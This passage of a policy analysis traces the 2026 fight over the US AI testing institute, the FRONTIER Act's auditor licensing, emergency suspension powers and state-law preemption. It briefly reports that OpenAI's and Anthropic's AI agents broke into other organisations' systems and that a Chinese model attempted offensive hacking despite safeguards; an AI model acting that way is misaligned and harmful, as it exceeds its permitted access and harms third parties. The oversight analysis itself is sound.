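On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As introduced, it does not codify the institute or mention it. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license auditors and receive reports. The Commerce Secretary could fold the institute into that office, keep it separate, or close it.

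| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | established by law for three years | not mentioned |
| Money for it | $100 million a year, plus fees | none specified |
| Who licenses the auditors | the institute | the new Under Secretary |
| Which developers need a licensed auditor | over $500 million revenue in the previous year | over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
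| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws it would block | laws specifically on developing AI models | new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks |
| End of the preemption | three years | none |

Both versions apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. The July bill also has a middle tier, in which a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish its safety framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year. Only the largest companies would need a licensed organization, which would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

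The auditors would get unredacted access to the largest developers' records, systems and staff, and would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for claims that their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The developers would get no such immunity. The auditors' immunity would protect small auditing firms from bankruptcy, but the main penalty for a careless audit would be losing the licence.

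A licensed auditor can give a developer much of what the institute does, including an outside opinion to show customers and courts. The institute's remaining advantage is its classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. If the July bill had become law unchanged, the largest developers would have needed the institute less and would have had no legal reason to defend it.

The sponsors may not have turned against the institute. The Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) described the bill as part of the broader June framework, so they may have planned to establish the institute in separate legislation. Separate legislation would still have split the institute from the preemption, and some developers had most reason to support the two together.

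**The power to stop a model.** The Fable intervention seems relevant to the bill's section on emergency orders, although the sponsors did not cite it in their release. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The process would work like this:

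1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To go on, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
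4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington. It generally cannot challenge a provisional one before then, except on constitutional grounds.

At $50 million a week, a full provisional order would cost a developer about $320 million before it reached a judge. None of the four coalition demands in 2024 involved nearly that much government power. But the bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. A developer that had watched Anthropic lose two models over a weekend might accept the new power in exchange for that limit.

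The limit covers only actions based in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to repeat the Fable controls could still use ordinary export law by saying that it was protecting trade secrets from China, or that a jailbreak was serious but not catastrophic.

The institute could still have a role in this process. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them, and the institute would be the natural choice to write both the methods and the assessment. But a provisional order needs no assessment, so the first 45 days could pass without any tester's opinion.

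### The objections to the bargain

The June draft drew criticism from people who had campaigned for the institute, including Brad Carson, whose group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped lead the 2024 letters. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, although her draft would have established the institute in law and given it ten times its funding. The group evidently valued the states' freedom to legislate more than the institute.

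Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did too little to justify displacing state laws. Neither he nor Carson accused the sponsors of using the institute as cover for preemption. The July bill could support that charge, because it dropped the institute and made the preemption permanent. The strongest evidence against the suspicion is that the bill also narrowed the preemption from all laws aimed at development to three subjects, and let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties. The word "new" in the July text is unclear. It could protect laws already in force, such as SB 53, or it could mean any duty beyond the federal ones.

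The trade group NetChoice objected from the other side. Patrick Hedger, its director of policy, told Roll Call that the group supported the effort in general, but he disliked its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements, which he thought could expose trade secrets and private records. Auditors with full access to a developer's systems create that risk, and the July bill tries to reduce it with security protocols and redactions. But the audits and data sharing were also the parts of the draft that a company couldn't decline.

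Companies also had ways to escape state laws without an institute. Pillsbury reported that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was pushing for preemption in Congress. xAI signed its testing agreement the same year, but there is no sign that either the agreement or the Justice Department's support was a condition of the other.

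### What each one supported

OpenAI's is the only full developer proposal from the summer of 2026 described here. The positions of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta below come mostly from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show where those companies stood on the two House texts. None of the requests would have stopped the White House from silencing the institute, although OpenAI's disclosure rule would have made silencing it less effective.

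| | Existence | Money | Independence | Power | What it wanted alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | permanent, by statute | "sufficient funding", no sum | developers publish the findings; no protection for staff | required tests, no power to block | preemption of state laws on frontier safety; deadlines for testers |
| Anthropic (2025) | preserve it | more staff and classified computing | no guarantee of publication requested | required testing if evidence shows critical national security risks | nothing in its section on testing |
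| Google (2024, 2025) | by statute in 2024; a role for NIST in 2025 | "necessary resources" in 2024 | no protection requested | voluntary tests | preemption of state laws on frontier models; one test that other countries accept |
| Microsoft (2024, 2025) | by statute | "necessary resources" | no protection requested in the 2024 letters | signed a letter that praised the lack of regulatory authority | reportedly lobbied for the ten-year bar on state laws |
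| Meta (2024, 2025) | by statute | "necessary resources" | no protection requested in the 2024 letters | signed the same letter; rejected British rules | reportedly lobbied for the same bar |
| Information Technology Industry Council (2024) | by statute | "necessary resources" | no protection requested in the 2024 letters | led the letter that praised the lack of regulatory authority | a voice for companies in writing guidelines |
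| NetChoice (2025, 2026) | general support for the June draft, which would establish it | the same draft's $100 million a year | objected to data-sharing duties | objected to the audits | an end to the "patchwork" of state laws |

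## July to December 2026: a weakened institute and a new Congress

The US institute still had no permanent director on 8 November, more than three months after Chris Fall resigned, according to the Associated Press (AP). Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect the staff still at the institute, told the AP that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office.

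White House involvement probably began earlier than that. In October CNA relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. If the dates are right, Cairncross was already co-managing the institute in June, when he and other officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments.

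There is a reasonable case for moving the testers closer to the president. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the institute seemed to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Officials and business leaders who had influence with the president made that decision among themselves. Testers working in the same building might have had more influence, and the Associated Press reported that some people thought the move could also bring the institute more money.

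Critics told the agency that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Both sides may be right, and the institute could gain influence while losing independence. Developers have little reason to object to this. If the White House listens when a test goes well, that could protect them from another sudden shutdown, and they usually lose nothing when a bad result stays private.

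The instruction to stop publishing model assessments had at least one exception. In July, a month after the institute had to stop, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by the American and British institutes. Khanna (2026) quoted its finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. But Khanna complained that the American institute no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study.

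The companies also lost some publicity. White House officials had the institute take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. For a developer that signed partly for its reputation, the announcement was the most visible benefit it had received.

### Questions from Congress

Republican senator Ted Budd had asked in June for the institute to resume publishing. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and Cairncross (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They asked which agencies judged a model's risk, what part the institute played, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal when officials restricted its model.

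The senators were reacting to the Fable intervention, and their letter describes how it ended. Officials restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted all the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The two sides negotiated this in private. At $50 million a week, an 18-day shutdown would cost a developer almost $130 million. The senators concluded that a predictable process for evaluating models ultimately needs a statute, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for in June.

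On 10 August the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published a request to Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Three days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. He asked why the White House had removed two directors, why the institute had deleted documents about its testing agreements, and why it couldn't publish its assessments. He wanted answers by 1 September.

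In November the Associated Press mentioned Congress's questions but no answer to them. The White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about the institute, and pointed instead to Trump's new AI coordinating group and a report he had commissioned on risks. Democrats were in the minority in August, so officials could ignore them fairly safely. From January, Democrats will run the committees and can issue subpoenas.

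### OpenAI in July, and the August framework

OpenAI was the only developer that the Associated Press named as asking for more money and support for the institute. Its June blueprint had called for a permanent, better-funded body. On 15 July, the company's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) said that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that this work should strengthen the institute.

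In its June blueprint, OpenAI wanted the institute to be the government's primary body for frontier safety. In July, Lehane asked only that Congress "carefully consider" the institute's part in testing and its relationship with other agencies. He also described the institute as "strengthened under President Trump", without mentioning that about five weeks earlier the White House had told it to stop publishing.

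He may have been thinking of 2025, when the administration gave the institute new tasks. OpenAI was also in talks with the administration about the coming cyber tests, and public complaints might have hurt both the talks and the institute. But the statement is weak evidence that OpenAI would defend the institute against the White House, because it repeated a request the company had already made and left out the administration's part in the institute's troubles.

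Lehane said states could create a "de facto national standard" without Congress if they kept passing laws that mirrored one another, as he thought California, New York and Illinois had. The common elements would be a published safety framework, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He said states should leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts. A developer that succeeded with this plan would need preemption less, since obeying identical laws in three states takes little more work than obeying one. It would still have a reason to want a federal tester, because a state that trusted the federal tests might not set up its own.

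Stanciuc reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the federal framework for cyber testing by its deadline and was discussing next steps. The framework covers only hacking, so it didn't replace the institute's work on biological and chemical weapons. Lehane had wanted a "consistent and repeatable" process, and had complained that developers were submitting models before the rules were ready. Because officials kept the testing metrics secret, outsiders can't tell whether he got the process he wanted.

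The developers therefore helped shape a process in which the institute was one participant among several. Their involvement doesn't show that they preferred this arrangement. The June order had already given security agencies the main role, and a company that refused to take part would have had less influence on the tests and probably more trouble with officials.

### Evaluators inside the companies, and the Accord

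Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace the development of new models and committed Anthropic to having evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also agreed to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord also covers internal controls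 and board committees, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reported that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

In one respect this returned the companies to their position in July 2023, when they promised the Biden White House they would use outside experts of their own choosing. But in 2026 the government still relied on auditors and company boards even though it had a testing institute with agreements already in place.

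The following Sunday Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
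- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office.

None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the institute. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group in New York, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael made model safety a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy is more common in national security work, so the choice could also make it harder for the institute to resume publishing.

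### Do private evaluators add to government testing or replace it?

In an interview with the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked "what role does government testing actually play" if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

Private evaluators can do work that an office with $10 million a year can't. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the agency that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, but a tester has to look at every step the agent took to find a huge mistake it made on the way. Reviewing thousands of runs this way takes many people and long access to a company's systems, which embedded evaluators would have. The institute could then concentrate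 on weapons and cyberattacks, where it can draw on classified knowledge, and on writing methods for private evaluators. OpenAI's July statement lists independent audits and federal testing as separate elements of one framework, so at least one developer presents them as complements.

The argument that private evaluators are replacing the institute is stronger when the benefit is reputation. A company can't easily impress customers with a test whose results the government won't publish. The institute had already lost ground in 2026, at first to its British counterpart rather than to private firms. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found, but none that the US institute had found. The US institute may have found weaknesses that the companies or the government kept private, but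 a customer reading those documents would still conclude that the British tests were the ones that mattered.

Private evaluators can fill the same gap at home, on terms that suit the company better. The Associated Press pointed out that developers can limit these evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. A developer can also leave its agreement with the institute, which isn't binding either, but leaving a government programme tends to attract attention. When Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute, the press noticed within weeks. A company that switched to a less demanding auditor the following year might not make the news.

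Letting developers choose their auditor also makes a passed audit weaker evidence of safety, because customers can't see how many firms a developer approached. Suppose five firms offer audits, and each independently has a 30% chance of being lenient enough to pass a model with a serious fault. A developer that can sound out all five before hiring one has about an 83% chance of finding a lenient firm. If it had to use a single government office that was no stricter than the firms, its chance would be 30%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real auditors would worry about their reputations and a pledge as public as Amodei's would be embarrassing to water down.

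Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said at a Washington conference on 1 December that his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, replied that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. He suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. NIST and the institute could also define what audits measure, which would give them a role in a system of private audits even if they tested few models themselves.

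Private evaluators can partly replace the institute for companies. A developer that wants an evaluation to show customers can probably get one from a private firm. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent still needs the government's specialists, so it would want the institute to stay open, but it doesn't particularly need the institute to publish.

### The election

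Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

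The industry had prepared for this election by setting up two funds in 2025, Leading the Future and Meta's own, both aimed at limiting state AI laws. Whatever the funds achieved in particular races, the new majority looks less likely than the old one to override strict state laws.

Testing also has possible supporters besides the developers, including some in the new Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and assess the causes of incidents. Outside Congress, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and government authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks, a power OpenAI's blueprint would have denied the institute.

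### From a ceiling to a floor

On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to establish the institute in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That bill is probably why the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a month later, could leave the institute out.

The preemption in the FRONTIER Act's July text covered state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the text left some doubt about whether it applied to laws already in force. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, reports that the sponsor's summary named three existing laws it would override: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors therefore seem to have intended a binding but narrow limit on state regulation.

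On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people more than the federal bill would survive, and weaker ones would give way. She hadn't published the full text by the end of November. The July bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and if that deadline stays, the two versions would treat state reporting rules like this:

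| A hypothetical state rule | July version | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Report within 15 days | barred | gives way |
| Report within 24 hours | barred | survives |
| Report within 15 days, but for smaller incidents too | barred | unclear |

The last row is the difficult one because its rule is weaker than the federal one in one respect and stronger in another. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is "more protective". Unless the bill names someone, the courts would have to decide, probably after several years of lawsuits.

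A federal floor doesn't give the industry the single rulebook it has asked for, because it removes only the state rules that are least burdensome for developers. If three states set deadlines of 24, 48 and 96 hours, a developer could work to 24 hours everywhere, which is manageable. But if one state had the shortest deadline, another the strictest audit and a third the most demanding disclosure rules, the developer would have to satisfy all three.

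According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarised, the new version would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers would face disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Who supports which version

The public endorsements mostly concern the July text. On 28 July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it, and CCIA wasn't among them. The consumer group Public Knowledge announced its support in a release carried by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser, quoted in another release there, had been worried by the June draft but now praised the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Supporters who liked the bill because it displaced fewer state laws should like a floor even more.

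Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped lead the 2024 campaign for the institute, was only partly satisfied in July. Its president, Brad Carson, objected in a statement that the market for private audits would take years to set up, while the preemption would take effect immediately and never expire. A federal floor would fix much of this, because the stricter state laws would stay in force while the auditors got ready. But a weak state audit rule might still lapse before any federal audit had begun.

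*Congress moves at tech pace* warned that nothing tied the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the transparency rules, the bar on state laws would remain with nothing to replace those rules. A floor would also reduce this danger, because a state law would presumably be more protective than a federal duty that no longer existed, and so would survive.

No developer had taken a clear public position on the November outline by early December. In his July article, Lehane called many provisions of the Obernolte and Trahan proposals thoughtful but warned against "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. This suggests that OpenAI could probably accept a floor if the states kept to the three common elements, but would like it much less if any went further. Anthropic may find a floor easier to accept because it has backed strict state laws, although Amodei agreed in 2025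 that a federal transparency law could supersede them.

CCIA gives the clearest industry view. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said at the December conference, where he called for a "harmonized national approach". He argued mainly that inconsistent rules are most costly for small businesses and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard. This is a fair point about consumer rules that apply to thousands of companies, but it is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, because few of the developers it covers are small.

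The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than nine-tenths of this is extra tax revenue that he attributes to faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and seems unlikely to persuade a Democratic House by itself.

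### The test now under way

In 2024 nobody offered the companies an institute with only a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, so their support for the institute never conflicted with their dislike of state laws. They could get a similar offer in 2027 if Congress considers a floor and a statute for the institute together.

The institute's value as a bargaining chip is (p₁ − p₀) × V, where p₁ − p₀ is the gain in the odds of passage and V is the yearly saving from escaping state rules. V shrinks under a federal floor because the expensive state rules survive. If laws stricter than the federal bill account for $150 million of a $200 million saving, V falls to $50 million. With the same 20-point gain in the odds, the institute's value drops from $40 million a year to $10 million. That gain may also disappear, because Trahan doesn't need the institute to win Democratic votes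 for a floor, and the July bill already used licensed auditors for the compulsory checks.

A company that wanted the institute mainly as part of a trade over state laws would therefore have little reason to lobby for it next year, while one that wanted its expertise, or some protection against another Fable, would still have a reason. The two could be told apart by whether they support a bill for the institute alone, or ask Trahan to write the institute into hers. Funding is a simpler test. Congress could raise the institute's $10 million through the annual spending bills without settling preemption, so a developer that asked for this would be asking only for better testing.

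### The last weeks of the old Congress

*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report of 24 November in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, said Obernolte still hoped the House would approve the summer's legislation before the new Congress starts on 3 January. It described a bill that would establish the institute by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the same yearly sum as in the June draft. Even if the House passed the bill, it would still need approval from the Senate and the president within a few weeks, and the 2024 bills expired at this stage.

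The year-end defence bill is again the obvious vehicle for legislation on AI testing, but other subjects have taken priority. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to include limits on AI chip exports, backed by Speaker Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Crowell & Moring also expects any action on AI before January to concern chips. In July, the Senate failed even to begin debating its version of the bill.

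In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to use the defence bill to extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The law protects companies from liability when they share such information, and would otherwise expire on 11 December. The signatories included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, which led both of the 2024 letters for the institute. The council may have lobbied for the institute separately. But it is easier to organise 35 associations around a law that has a deadline and protects thousands of companies than around a testing office that directly serves a handful of developers.

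At the December conference, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, didn't expect one either. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If they are right, the institute will probably have no statute through 2027, and Lutnick and the White House will keep deciding who runs it and what it may publish.
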